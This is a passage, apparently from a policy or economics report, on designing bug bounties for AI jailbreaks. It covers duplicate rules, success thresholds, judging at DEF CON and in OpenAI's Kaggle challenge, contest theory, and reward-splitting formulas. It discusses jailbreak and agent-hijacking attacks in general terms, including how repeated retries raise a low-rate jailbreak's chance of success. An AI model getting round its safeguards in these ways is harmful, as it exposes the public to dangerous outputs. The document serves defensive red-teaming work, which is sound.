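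Technique is the best starting point, and the developer can then check the grouping by experiment. Once it has a fix for Asha's jailbreak, it reruns Ben's and Carla's. If Ben's fails but Carla's still works, the developer has more to fix and should treat Carla's as a separate finding. The crash study reached its count of nine similarly, by checking which fix stopped which crash. The approach also fits the principle in Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* that a company should pay for any eligible report that causes it to make a change. But Carla has to wait for a fix that may take months, so the programme needs a deadline after which a judge decides on the technique alone.

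Judges can also disagree about how general a technique is. One may count two kinds of disguise as separate techniques, while another counts them as one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) avoids a yes-or-no answer by breaking each jailbreak into components and measuring the overlap. It sets aside any components that every jailbreak in the pool has, then divides the number of components two jailbreaks share by the number of different components they have between them. If each has three remaining components and they share two, they have four different components between them, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

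The method then converts the overlaps into an effective number of distinct jailbreaks. For two jailbreaks with equal weight and an overlap of *r*, the formula reduces to:

effective number = 2² / (2 + 2*r*) = 2 / (1 + *r*)

Two jailbreaks with nothing in common count as 2, identical ones count as 1, and a pair with an overlap of 0.5 counts as about 1.33. The leaderboard uses this count to avoid overstating how many different attacks succeeded, not to set rewards. A bounty could use it to budget for variants, but someone would still have to list the components, and a finder who would lose money may dispute the list.

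### How often an attack has to work

A model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply on the tenth, so a programme has to state how many successes it requires in how many attempts. OpenAI announced its 50% threshold for agent hijacking without giving a number of attempts.

The number of attempts makes a large difference to the error rate. If the developer tries an attack ten times and requires five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 40% will pass about 37% of the time, and one with a true success rate of 60% will fail about 17% of the time. With 100 attempts and 50 required successes, these error rates fall to about 3% and 2%.

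A chance failure in testing can also send the money to the wrong person. Suppose Asha's jailbreak fails a ten-attempt test and the developer rejects it, then Ben's nearly identical prompt passes a week later. Before paying Ben, the developer should rerun Asha's prompt on the same model version with the same number of attempts, and treat her report as the first if it passes.

A 50% threshold suits agent hijacking better than jailbreaks in dangerous fields. Someone attacking another person's agent may get only one chance with each victim, whereas someone misusing a chatbot can keep asking. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, a user who makes 60 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer notices and closes the account. The developer should want to hear about that jailbreak if one good answer could do serious harm.

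Universal jailbreaks face a stricter test than the published rules may suggest. A prompt with an independent 50% chance of success on each of five questions will clear all five in a single pass only about 3% of the time. To have an even chance of clearing them all, it must work about 87% of the time on each question, or 93% for the ten questions in OpenAI's 2025 bounty. A programme should therefore say whether participants may retry a question that fails.

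A report also needs a record of failed attempts, because a reporter who runs an attack 200 times and submits only the ten best results can make a rare event look reliable. The OLMo event's software prevented this by logging every prompt and response, so judges could see the attempts the reporter had left out.

### How judges assessed novelty at DEF CON and on Kaggle

The OLMo event was held at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, in August 2024. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. They judged each report on significance, evidence and consistency (whether the behaviour contradicted the model's published documentation).

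The documentation therefore determined what counted as new. It stated that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups, according to *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a participant's account for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. A single bad answer was consistent with that rate, so a participant had to show that the model failed more often than stated. This was unfamiliar to people used to finding individual security holes. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, most commonly because the reporter had given one example of a known kind of failure instead of showing a systematic flaw.

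On the first day, the judges offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants responded with many single-prompt jailbreaks, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped accepting jailbreaks for the $50 payment. After that, participants with jailbreaks had to show a more general failure and compete for $500.

The small payments also seem to have helped one participant, a security engineer who relied heavily on single jailbreaks. The engineer was frustrated when the rule changed, but went on to win two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments. This is the judges' impression of one participant, and nobody ran the event without the small payments for comparison. McGregor and colleagues still recommend recognising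 single examples and limiting how many examples people can claim for.

Judges should distinguish the number of prompts from the number of flaws. The winner of the prize for best single submission, who wrote the CSET account, began with eight prompts that got OLMo to give false legal information. The judges asked for 20, so the winner added 12 by asking about different legal documents that did not exist. At $50 a prompt, the 20 variations would have earned $1,000 as separate findings. The judges treated them as evidence of one flaw, and the organisers changed the documentation to warn users about professional advice.

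A year later OpenAI ran a much larger competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. The target was gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run. Under the rules in Sculley, Marks and Howard's *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), each team could submit up to five findings in three weeks and compete for ten prizes of $50,000. Judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and the quality of the method.

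The novelty scale gave 0 to a duplicate of a known vulnerability, 1 to a simple variation, 2 to a combination of known elements in a new context, 5 to a substantially new route, and 10 to a breakthrough that opened a new class of vulnerability. Teams kept their findings private until the deadline, and the time of each edit helped determine who had priority.

A finding that lacked novelty lost points under this scale but was not necessarily disqualified. If the judges simply added the five scores, a known flaw could still get 40 points out of 50. That is tolerable in a contest with ten fixed prizes, but a bounty that pays for each valid report would need a minimum novelty score. Having two judges score a sample separately would also be sensible, because people can easily disagree about whether a finding is a simple variation or a new context.

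Reproducibility was easier to judge because everyone could run the same copy of the model. A score of 5 required a fully scripted run that gave the same result each time, and a 10 required an automatic demonstration that worked across variations. A script that fixes the model's random choices can reproduce a one-in-a-thousand failure every time, so testing variations gives a better idea of how often users would encounter the failure.

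*Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), by MCML, a German machine-learning centre whose researchers took part, reports that the competition drew more than 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries. Each team could submit up to five findings, so the judges could have faced more than 3,000. Fewer than one entry in 60 could win a prize. Durner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, reports that fifteen teams from among the winners and honourable mentions later presented their work. Because the prize fund was fixed, a mistake about duplicates could change who won but could not increase what OpenAI paid.

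### What broad and narrow definitions encourage

A broad definition of a duplicate keeps costs down but leaves some useful work unpaid. If the developer matches reports by technique and never reruns them, Carla gets nothing, even if training on biology prompts left her chemistry jailbreak working. Other people will learn not to look for variants of reported techniques. The developer may then believe its fix is complete because nobody has a reason to test it. Broad definitions also make it easier for a company to claim it already knew about an issue.

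A narrow definition of "the same flaw" rewards people for looking for variants, but it also pays for trivial rewording. At DEF CON in 2024, a flood of $50 jailbreaks arrived in less than a day, even though most people were typing their prompts into a web page. A language model can now reword a prompt hundreds of times in minutes. A narrow definition also tempts finders to split one finding into many.

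The wording of the rules can affect what people find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an AI attacker follow 45 versions of instructions adapted from real exercises, in 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. The study did not test duplicate rules, and people may respond differently from an AI attacker. Still, the results are a reason to explain a duplicate rule with pairs of examples, as CodeHawks does, rather than with a definition alone.

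Partial credit is a compromise between the two. Some crash-analysis tools keep both a broad and a narrow signature for each crash because, as *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) explains, neither works well all the time. A bounty could likewise group reports by technique, then use the topic, version and safeguard to decide what each one adds. Ben's two changed words add nothing to Asha's report, so he would get only what the programme pays for a duplicate. Carla showed that the technique also works in chemistry, which might earn her 25% or 50% of a full reward, or all of it if her jailbreak still works after the fix.

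The same approach can deal with a weak report that arrives first. Say a developer pays Asha $5,000 for a jailbreak that gets the model to answer one question, and Carla later shows that the same technique works on the whole set, a result worth $25,000. The developer could let Asha keep her $5,000 and pay Carla the remaining $20,000. It would spend no more than if the stronger report had come first, and Carla would still have a good reason to find out how far a known technique can go.

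## Deciding whether only the first finder should be paid

A first-only rule is simple and limits what the developer pays for each flaw, but later finders do the same work without pay. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s because patents work in much the same way. Several firms may pay for research into the same invention, but only one gets the patent, and that firm can stop the others from selling what they invented independently.

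### Why a large prize attracts too many searchers

Suppose a flaw is worth $10,000 to a developer, who offers the whole $10,000 to the first person to report it. Each searcher spends $500 worth of time and has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, independently of the others. If *n* people search, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Everyone is equally likely to win, so each searcher can expect to earn:

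10,000 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / *n*

With 19 searchers this comes to $519, enough to cover the cost. With 20 it comes to $494, so the twentieth person stays away.

Nineteen is far too many, because an extra searcher helps only if everyone else fails. The seventh searcher adds an expected $524 (0.2 × 0.8⁶ × $10,000), slightly more than the search costs. The eighth adds only $419, so the efficient number is seven.

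| Searchers | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Expected value of the search | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 79% | $7,903 | $3,500 | $4,403 |
| 19 | 99% | $9,856 | $9,500 | $356 |

The nineteenth person adds $36 of value but can expect to earn $519. The other $483 comes out of the first 18 people's expected earnings, and a newcomer has no reason to care about their loss.

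*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models firms racing for an invention. In the model, each firm pays for its research at the start, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. Each firm spends more than is best for the group because it ignores how its spending lowers its rivals' chances of winning. If research also needs a certain scale to be productive, firms keep entering until none expects a profit. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published a related model in 1980.

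Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed the costs in Loury's model so that firms pay for research as they go and stop when one of them wins. A firm with more rivals then spends more on research, rather than less as Loury found. But too many firms enter in both models.

A developer can bring the number back to seven by offering a smaller prize or by inviting only seven people. A prize of about $4,430 would just cover the costs of seven searchers, and it would have to reach about $4,810 to attract an eighth. If the developer keeps the $10,000 prize and invites only seven people, each can expect to win $1,129 on average, more than twice what the search costs. The developer therefore keeps the savings if it reduces the prize, but passes them to the searchers if it limits invitations.

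These remedies make sense only if the prize is close to what the finding is worth. If the flaw could cause $200,000 of harm and the prize is still $10,000, a twentieth searcher would add $576 of value but would not join. Stopping a model from helping with a biological weapon could easily be worth far more than OpenAI's $50,000 reward, so its programme may well have too few searchers. The example also ignores speed. In Loury's model, the first success comes sooner when more firms compete, which matters to a developer if attackers are looking for the same flaw.

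Dividing the $10,000 equally among everyone who finds the flaw would not change how many people enter, as long as they are equally good and care only about their average earnings. The developer still pays $10,000 whenever anyone finds the flaw, and each searcher still earns the same amount on average. But sharing makes each searcher's income steadier. With 19 searchers, each has a 20% chance of earning something if finders share the prize, but only about a 5% chance if only the first finder is paid. Searchers who dislike risk will therefore prefer sharing, while those who are faster than average will prefer the first-only rule.

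Cheaper searching makes the crowding worse. If an AI tool cut the cost of a search to $50 without changing the 20% chance of success, about 200 people would enter, but the efficient number would rise only to 17. On average, 40 of the 200 would report the same flaw. If all the searchers used the same model and tended to fail together, the extra ones would add even less.

### When nobody knows whether a flaw exists

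The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows there is a flaw to find. But people looking for a universal jailbreak for a new model usually don't know whether one exists, and they become less hopeful as others fail. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies how a sponsor should run a contest under this uncertainty.

Suppose two people are looking for a universal jailbreak, and both believe there is a 50% chance that the model has one. If it does, each has a 50% chance of finding it in any month of searching. The contest lasts two months, a month's search costs $1,020, and the prize is $10,000. The developer gains nothing from a second jailbreak.

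Both people search in the first month. A success is worth $7,500 on average, because the other person has an even chance of succeeding in the same month and taking half the prize. The first month's search is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 × $7,500 = $1,875, well above its cost.

Now suppose the developer announces every success immediately and pays only the first finder. If the month ends without an announcement, each person knows that both have failed. There was a 12.5% chance that a jailbreak existed and both missed it, and a 50% chance that there was none, so the chance that one exists is now:

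0.125 / (0.125 + 0.5) = 20%

A second month is worth at most $1,000 (0.2 × 0.5 × $10,000), even if the other person gives up. That is less than $1,020, so both stop.

Instead, the developer could keep all successes secret until the end of the second month, then divide the prize equally among everyone who found a jailbreak. Someone who failed in the first month now has to consider two possibilities. There is a 1 in 6 chance that the other person succeeded. In that case a jailbreak certainly exists, and another month gives a 50% chance of half the prize, which is worth $2,500. There is a 5 in 6 chance that the other person failed too, and then another month is worth $750 if both continue. On average, the second month is worth:

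1/6 × 2,500 + 5/6 × 750 = about $1,042

Both people therefore keep searching, and the chance that somebody finds a jailbreak rises from 37.5% to 46.9% with no increase in the prize. A person who has failed keeps going partly because the other may have succeeded, in which case a jailbreak exists and half the prize is still available.

The developer has to hide successes and share the prize together, because neither change works alone.

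| Contest | Value of a second month after failing in the first | What the searchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Successes announced, first finder takes all | At most $1,000; nothing if the other succeeded | Stop |
| Successes announced, prize shared | At most $1,000 if the other failed; $2,500 if the other succeeded | Continue only if the other has already succeeded |
| Successes hidden, first finder takes all | At most $833 | Stop |
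| Successes hidden, prize shared | About $1,042 | Continue |

Announcing successes and sharing the prize is wasteful here, because the only person who searches in the second month is looking for something the developer already has. If only the first finder is paid, hiding successes is also worse than announcing them, because people worry that someone has already won.

In the hidden shared contest, the two people spend an average of $1,530 more on searching, and the chance of a find rises by 9.4 percentage points. The gain exceeds the added cost only if the flaw is worth more than $16,320. Halac and colleagues likewise find that a sponsor who counts the searchers' costs should prefer the hidden contest only if a success is worth well over the available prize. A universal jailbreak in a dangerous field could be worth that much, but a minor flaw would not be.

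With more than two searchers, the best design depends on how much they would value a share of the prize. If a searcher would quit after learning that one other person had succeeded, the developer should announce the first success and pay only that finder. If a searcher would continue even if everyone else had succeeded, the developer should hide the successes and share the prize equally. Between these cases, the developer should stay silent until a certain number of people have succeeded, then announce this and divide the prize among them. Halac and colleagues prove this for contests in which an earlier finder never gets a smaller share than a later one.

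The condition for complete secrecy is hard to meet in a large programme. With 20 participants, a $50,000 prize could come to $2,500 each, and few people would spend another month looking for a jailbreak for that. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. In one example, it fails with more than three searchers, yet hiding successes still works better with 13.

The theory also assumes a fixed budget. Halac and colleagues contrast their result with an early version of *Experimentation in organizations* (Moroni, 2022), in which full disclosure is best for a sponsor with no budget limit. The later version adds that a sponsor may do better to give equally able people different assignments. A developer running a bounty could similarly pay some participants to test areas that the others neglect.

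### Testing the theory with poker chips

In *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, Deck and Kimbrough (2017) tried all four contests with 56 people, most of them undergraduates, at a university in Alaska. Drawing poker chips from a bag stood in for research. Participants could keep $6 or give it up to have a chip drawn for a chance at a $40 prize. There was an 80% chance that the bag contained some winning green chips; otherwise, it contained only black ones. Each person had a partner and up to two draws. The experimenters wanted to know who would pay for a second draw after the first one failed.

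Hiding failures made a large difference when a win was likely. If three quarters of the chips in a good bag were green, the share of people who drew again was 60 percentage points higher in the hidden shared contest than in the public first-only contest. This is because the chance that the bag is good is 50% after one failed draw but only 20% after two. If only a quarter of the chips in a good bag were green, the chance would still be 69% after two failures, so seeing them would discourage people less.

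Theory predicted that the public first-only contest would do better in that harder case, but Deck and Kimbrough found no significant difference. People in the hidden first-only contest also kept drawing when they should have stopped. The hidden shared contest did better than theory predicted, performing at least as well as the public first-only contest at every level of difficulty.

Sharing a prize after announcing successes led people to duplicate each other's efforts, as expected. When three quarters of the chips were green, people were 59 percentage points more likely to draw again if their partner had already succeeded than if both had failed.

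This is good evidence that news of other people's failures discourages searching, but weaker evidence about how to run a bounty. Participants knew the odds and the cost of each draw, while someone looking for a jailbreak has to guess both. Participants also all saw the contests in the same order, starting with the one that had hidden results and a shared prize, although they could go back and change their answers.

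### Inviting more people and planting flaws

Inviting more people can make it less likely that anyone finds a flaw. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a crowd in which each person knows their own search cost but not anyone else's, and searches only if that cost is below what they expect to win. A bigger crowd lowers everyone's expected winnings, so each person is less likely to search. In one example, the prize is $10,000, anyone who searches will find the flaw, and most people's costs are close to $10,000. The chance that someone finds it falls from 31.1% with two invited people to 29.2% with four, then starts to rise again.

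This is less of a worry for universal jailbreaks. Gersbach and colleagues show that if the object is hard enough to find, extra invitations always help, because one more searcher hardly reduces anyone else's chance of winning. But even an unlimited crowd may fail to find it if everyone has some minimum cost. With a $10,000 prize, a 50% chance of success for each searcher and costs spread evenly between $2,500 and $12,500, the chance of a find is 48% with ten invited people and never rises above about 80%, because most of a large crowd decides that competing is not worth it. People who search for fun or reputation are therefore valuable, as they take part even when the expected pay is low.

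They also find that a single prize gives the best chance of success, although it may not be the best choice for the sponsor once the payout is counted. Dividing one prize equally costs the sponsor the same amount however many people succeed. If a developer instead offers separate first and second prizes and only one person finds the flaw, it keeps the second prize, but people have less reason to take part.

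Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, suggest planting a flaw and paying people to find it. Searchers then know there is at least one flaw to find, and the developer can choose how hard it is to find. One planted flaw is enough in their model. Planting a flaw is most useful when the developer places a high value on finding real flaws, when real flaws are likely to exist, or when the budget is small.

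In the entry example, planting a flaw lets the developer promise a smaller prize for the same average payout. Without planting, the developer needed a $4,430 prize to attract seven people, because there was a 21% chance that nobody would find the flaw and collect the money. With a planted flaw that every searcher finds, a shared prize of $3,500 gives each of the seven $500, which covers their costs.

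But people might stop searching once they find the planted flaw. In the model, a searcher pays one fixed cost to look for every flaw at once, planted or real. In practice, a person hunting for jailbreaks can choose where to look and when to quit. The developer would therefore need to make the planted flaw hard enough to find that it requires a serious search, and still pay for real ones. It should also plant the flaw only in a test copy of the AI model, so that attackers cannot use it against the public.

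### Protecting people who find the same thing independently

Copyright and trade-secret law do not punish people who create the same thing independently, but patent law does. Maurer and Scotchmer (1998), in *The Independent-Invention Defense in Intellectual Property*, argue that patent law should also let independent inventors use what they invented. If *k* firms each spend *K* on research that one could have done alone, (*k* − 1) × *K* is wasted. Allowing every successful firm to sell the product would reduce the profit from inventing it, so fewer firms would try.

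To see the size of this effect in their model, suppose a single seller would earn $9 million and the research costs $2 million. If only the winner can sell, four firms enter, because a one in four chance of earning $9 million is worth $2.25 million on average. If all the inventors can sell, only three firms enter, because three sellers would earn $2.25 million each but four would earn $1.44 million each.

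When independent inventors share a market, they compete on price, which reduces their combined profit. Bounty hunters don't compete on price, so paying every independent finder of an AI flaw the full reward would increase their combined income. In the entry example, each searcher could expect 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000 from a $500 search no matter how many others took part, so nothing would discourage the next person from joining. The patent argument therefore supports recognising independent finders only if the total paid for each flaw stays limited.

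The practical side of the argument applies better to bounty programmes. Maurer and Scotchmer suspect that judges originally feared false claims of independent invention, since anyone can copy a published patent. They reply that software companies already prove independence with "clean rooms", where engineers work under supervision without access to a competitor's material. Dated logs of a finder's prompts could also help show independence, although they would be harder to trust if the finder kept them privately.

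Patent offices also had to decide what "first" means. Until 2013, the United States gave patents to the first inventor, while other countries were moving to the first person to file. Halac and colleagues point out that the old American rule gave firms a reason to keep their inventions quiet and often led them to share the rewards, so it had some of the advantages of a hidden shared contest. A bounty programme should still pay the first person to report a flaw, because the time of a report is easy to verify and an unreported flaw cannot be fixed.

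### How a race affects the quality of reports

People may hurry to be first even when coming second is not a disaster. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and upload them to a shared database, which records objective measures of quality. Hill and Stein measured each structure's importance by predicting how many citations it would attract. Scientists finished structures near the top of the range more than two months faster than those near the bottom, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

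Hill and Stein tested whether work on important proteins was worse only because those proteins are harder to study. They looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to cover many kinds of protein and who had less reason to publish first. Quality dropped less on important proteins in these groups than in others, which suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain the result. In a survey experiment, researchers who imagined a more competitive project also said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

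Other teams later repaired most of the damage. Improving a structure usually takes a new experiment, which costs an estimated $120,000. By that estimate, researchers had spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving rushed work.

These scientists could get credit even if they came second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that papers by second-place teams received 21% fewer citations. Those papers were also only 2.6% less likely to be published, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025). The 877 scientists Hill and Stein surveyed guessed, on average, that they had a 27% chance of losing a race, but the real figure was 3%.

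A bounty that pays nothing for second place gives people a stronger reason to rush. They may submit a jailbreak after testing it on one question, or leave out their failed attempts. This does less harm than rushing a protein structure, because the developer can ask for more tests without starting again, and an early warning lets it begin work on a fix. A programme can get most of the benefits of both early warning and thorough evidence by letting a short report hold the finder's place for a few days while they complete the evidence. It could also publish how often reports are duplicates, since people who overestimate the risk of being beaten will rush more than they need to.

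### Choosing a rule for AI flaws

Most of these models describe a sponsor who wants one success. That fits a private campaign built around one set of forbidden questions, but most bounty programmes are meant to find as many different flaws as possible. In those programmes, the rule on duplicates also affects where people look for flaws.

Suppose ten people can each search one of two parts of a system, and each part has one flaw with a $10,000 reward. A searcher has a 50% chance of finding the flaw in the easy part and a 20% chance in the hard part. If the developer pays every finder in full, all ten will search the easy part, where they expect to earn $5,000 instead of $2,000, and nobody will find the flaw in the hard part. If the developer pays a total of $10,000 for each flaw, six people will search the easy part and four the hard part, and they will find 1.57 flaws on average. The best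 split is four in the easy part and six in the hard part, which would find 1.68 on average. Raising the reward for the hard flaw to $16,000 would be enough to move two people from the easy part to the hard part.

In this example, people spread out because the total reward for each flaw is limited, whether the first finder takes the whole $10,000 or all the finders split it. A developer can therefore share rewards without losing this benefit, as long as extra finders do not increase the total by much.

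Counting the value of a second report changes the efficient number of searchers only slightly. In the entry example, a developer that valued a second independent report at $2,000 would want eight searchers instead of seven. One extra searcher would not justify paying every finder $10,000. But Halac and colleagues note that if the developer wanted a success from each participant, announcing successes and sharing the prize could sometimes be best.

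Hiding successes is difficult in a bounty that runs all year. Once someone reports a jailbreak, the developer will want to fix it, and the other participants will be testing a different model. The developer could keep a frozen copy for the contest, but only if the public uses a different version or a separate safeguard protects the public version. OpenAI's Kaggle competition avoided the problem because its downloadable model stayed the same until the deadline. A permanent programme has no such deadline, so it would have to set one for each flaw.

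Private programmes should be especially careful not to combine secrecy with a first-only rule. If participants have signed non-disclosure agreements and the developer does not tell them when someone wins, they may spend weeks trying to win a reward that is no longer available. Those who suspect this will stop early. The developer can announce that someone has won without revealing the jailbreak, or keep the result secret and share the reward among finders.

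Paying only the first finder, and promptly telling others when their reports are duplicates, is a sensible default for a public programme that accepts many kinds of flaw and receives few duplicates. Splitting the prize among finders is easier to justify when a developer has invited a small group to attack one difficult target, nobody knows whether they can succeed, and the prize is large enough that a share is still worth working for.

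## Dividing a reward among several finders

Until 2020, Mozilla gave the whole reward for a Firefox security bug to whoever reported it first. Mozilla's *Firefox’s Bug Bounty in 2019 and into the Future* (2020) explained that people who ran automated tests on the newest version of the browser could lose a reward to someone who had reported the same bug a few hours earlier. Mozilla wanted more people to run those tests, so it introduced a grace window, dividing the bounty among everyone who reported a bug within 72 hours of the first report.

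Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* now sets the window for sharing a reward at 48 hours. Outside researchers share only with each other. An outsider normally earns nothing for a bug that Mozilla's own staff have already reported, but can still be paid if the internal report has stalled and the new one makes a fix possible. Mozilla also gives its automated tools seven days to find the same bug. According to *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), Mozilla lengthened this period in March 2026 because duplicates had increased and some researchers were racing its tools.

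Most software companies still pay only the first finder. According to Google's *Duplicates*, researchers have lost rewards to people who reported the same bug days, hours, or in one case seconds earlier.

### The rules in use

Mozilla's AI programme, 0DIN, has a longer grace window than Firefox's. For flaws of medium or higher severity, everyone who reports within seven days of the first report shares the bounty equally. If the reports differ in quality, 0DIN splits the amount that the weaker report deserves and pays whoever sent the better one a "prorated" extra.

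Suppose Asha's report would earn $10,000 alone and Ben's would earn $6,000. Each gets half of the $6,000. If Asha also gets the whole $4,000 difference, her total is $7,000. If she gets only half of the difference, her total is $5,000, so Ben's weaker report halves her reward. 0DIN's terms do not define "prorated", so finders can't tell which result to expect.

For low-severity flaws, 0DIN pays by order of arrival. The first reporter gets 100% of the bounty, the second gets 50% and the third gets 20%. Later reporters get credit but no money, and nobody is eligible if the flaw was already public or the vendor already knew about it. The bounty for a low-severity flaw is at most about $500, so 0DIN would pay three finders at most about $850 in total.

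Smart-contract audit contests pay by formula. Code4rena gives 10 shares to a high-severity finding and 3 to a medium one, then reduces them according to the number of reports. If *n* people report the same high-severity bug, each gets:

10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ / *n*

Dividing by *n* splits the shares equally, and the factor of 0.85 shrinks the total by 15% for each additional report. The judge then picks the best report for publication, and its writer gets 30% more. With three finders, the writer of the best report gets 3.13 shares and the other two get 2.41 each.

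Code4rena used 0.9 instead of 0.85 in its earlier contests, and other companies adopted the older version. In Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution*, two people who find the same high-severity bug get 4.5 points each and three get 2.7 each, which matches the 0.9 formula. A newer Cantina page repeats those examples but has a different formula, 10 / (1 + 0.8(*n* − 1)), which would give 5.56 and 3.85 points.

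Contests between AI agents, programs that search the code by themselves, use similar rules. Under AgentArena's *Reward Distribution*, a high-severity bug starts with a weight of 16 and loses 1 for each duplicate, down to a minimum of 4. The agents that found it split the remaining weight equally.

Some of these contests have closed or are closing. AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'* (2026) reports that Code4rena is winding down and that Immunefi is taking on its bounty customers. Sherlock has marked its audit contests as deprecated and replaced them with its Audit Engine service, while Cantina still publishes rules for its competitions. A contest business can close for many reasons, so the closures are not evidence that the formulas failed.

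Audit Engine hires several security teams and uses AI tools to examine the same code. Sherlock measures how much their findings overlap and what each adds to the others' work. An AI developer could make the same measurements to decide whether another team is worth paying for.

### Converting contest points into dollars

Contest points are shares of a fixed pool of money, so their dollar value depends on what everyone else finds. Code4rena's *Historical info* gives the results of a contest for a project called Numoen, which had $42,500 for serious findings under the 0.9 formula. Participants earned about 31.4 shares in total, so each share was worth about $1,355. One person received $17,616 for a high-severity bug that nobody else found. That finding earned 13 shares, including the bonus for the best report. If nobody had found anything else, the same 13 shares would have been worth the whole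 $42,500.

The formula made unique findings far more valuable. A medium-severity bug that only one person found paid $5,285. When five people found another medium-severity bug, four of them got $533 each and the writer of the best report got $693.

Under the standard terms described by Zellic, the security company that ran these contests for Code4rena, 96% of the pool went back to the client if nobody found a medium- or high-severity bug.

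In a contest with many bugs, reducing the points for common findings moves money to rarer ones. But if every successful participant in a contest like OpenAI's Bio Bounty found the same jailbreak, the reduction would have no effect, because they would split the whole pool among themselves however few points each had.

A bounty could avoid this by fixing the dollar value of a point in advance. The table below uses a fixed value and applies each rule to a finding worth $10,000 before any bonus. The 100/50/20 row is for comparison only, since 0DIN would not pay $10,000 for a low-severity flaw.

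| Rule | One finder | Two finders | Three finders | Five finders | Total for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-only | $10,000 | $10,000; $0 | $10,000; two get $0 | $10,000; four get $0 | $10,000 |
| Equal split | $10,000 | $5,000 each | $3,333 each | $2,000 each | $10,000 |
| 100/50/20 | $10,000 | $10,000; $5,000 | $10,000; $5,000; $2,000 | The same; two get $0 | $17,000 |
| 0.9 formula | $10,000 | $4,500 each | $2,700 each | $1,312 each | $6,561 |
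| 0.85 formula | $10,000 | $4,250 each | $2,408 each | $1,044 each | $5,220 |
| 0.85 with 30% bonus | $13,000 | $5,525; $4,250 | $3,131; two get $2,408 | $1,357; four get $1,044 | $5,533 |
| Weight of 16, minus 1 per duplicate | $10,000 | $4,688 each | $2,917 each | $1,500 each | $7,500 |

The equal split assumes that all reports arrive within the grace window and are equally good. A finder who reports an hour after the window closes gets nothing.

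### When a second name pays

If later finders can earn money, a dishonest finder can submit one finding under several names to collect more. This is called a false-identity attack, or Sybil attack. Code4rena designed its formula partly to prevent it.

Suppose each of *n* finders gets *s*(*n*). An honest finder uses one name and gets *s*(*n*). If that person adds a second name, there are *n* + 1 reports and two of the payments go to the same person, who now gets 2 × *s*(*n* + 1). The second name never pays if:

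*s*(*n* + 1) ≤ *s*(*n*) / 2

Each extra report must cut everyone's payment by at least half. If this is true for every *n*, adding more than two names never pays either. For instance, three extra names would give the attacker four payments, but each would be at most an eighth of the original amount.

Under an equal split, a finder can gain by reporting under a second name unless no one else has found the same thing. If the reward is $10,000, a lone finder who adds a name gets two payments of $5,000, the same total as before. But a finder with one real rival can add a name and collect two of the three shares, or $6,667 instead of $5,000.

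The contest formulas are better, but a finder with rivals can still gain by reporting the same thing again under a second name. If there are already *n* reports, another one multiplies each payment by *q* × *n* / (*n* + 1), where *q* is 0.9 or 0.85 here. Because the finder then collects two payments, the second report is profitable if this multiplier is above one half. It is 0.45 or 0.425 for a lone finder, but 0.6 or about 0.57 for a finder with one real rival. To remove the gain, *q* would have to be at most 0.75 with one rival and at most two thirds with two, and this limit approaches 0.5 as the number of rivals grows.

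| Rule | Alone, one name | Alone, two names | One real rival, one name | One real rival, two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-only, attacker reports first | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Equal split | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $6,667 |
| 100/50/20, attacker reports first | $10,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 0.9 formula | $10,000 | $9,000 | $4,500 | $5,400 |
| 0.85 formula | $10,000 | $8,500 | $4,250 | $4,817 |
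| 10 / (1 + 0.8(*n* − 1)) | $10,000 | $11,111 | $5,556 | $7,692 |
| Weight of 16, minus 1 per duplicate | $10,000 | $9,375 | $4,688 | $5,833 |

The 100/50/20 rule is the easiest to abuse. A lone finder who reports the same flaw under three names collects the first, second and third payments, which add up to 170% of the bounty. This may be tolerable for 0DIN because it uses the rule only for low-severity flaws, where the extra 70% comes to about $350. For a universal jailbreak worth $50,000, the extra would be $35,000.

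Cantina's newer formula, as printed, would also reward a lone finder for using two names. If Cantina's examples are right and it uses the 0.9 formula, the mistake is only in the documentation, but a programme that copied the printed formula would create that incentive.

Extra names also take money from honest finders. Drastic Watermelon (2025), in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, calculates that if three honest people and one attacker find the same bug under the 0.9 formula, the attacker's second name cuts each honest finder's points by 28%. Lowering the factor to 0.85 nearly halves the most points an attacker can gain, but does not eliminate the gain.

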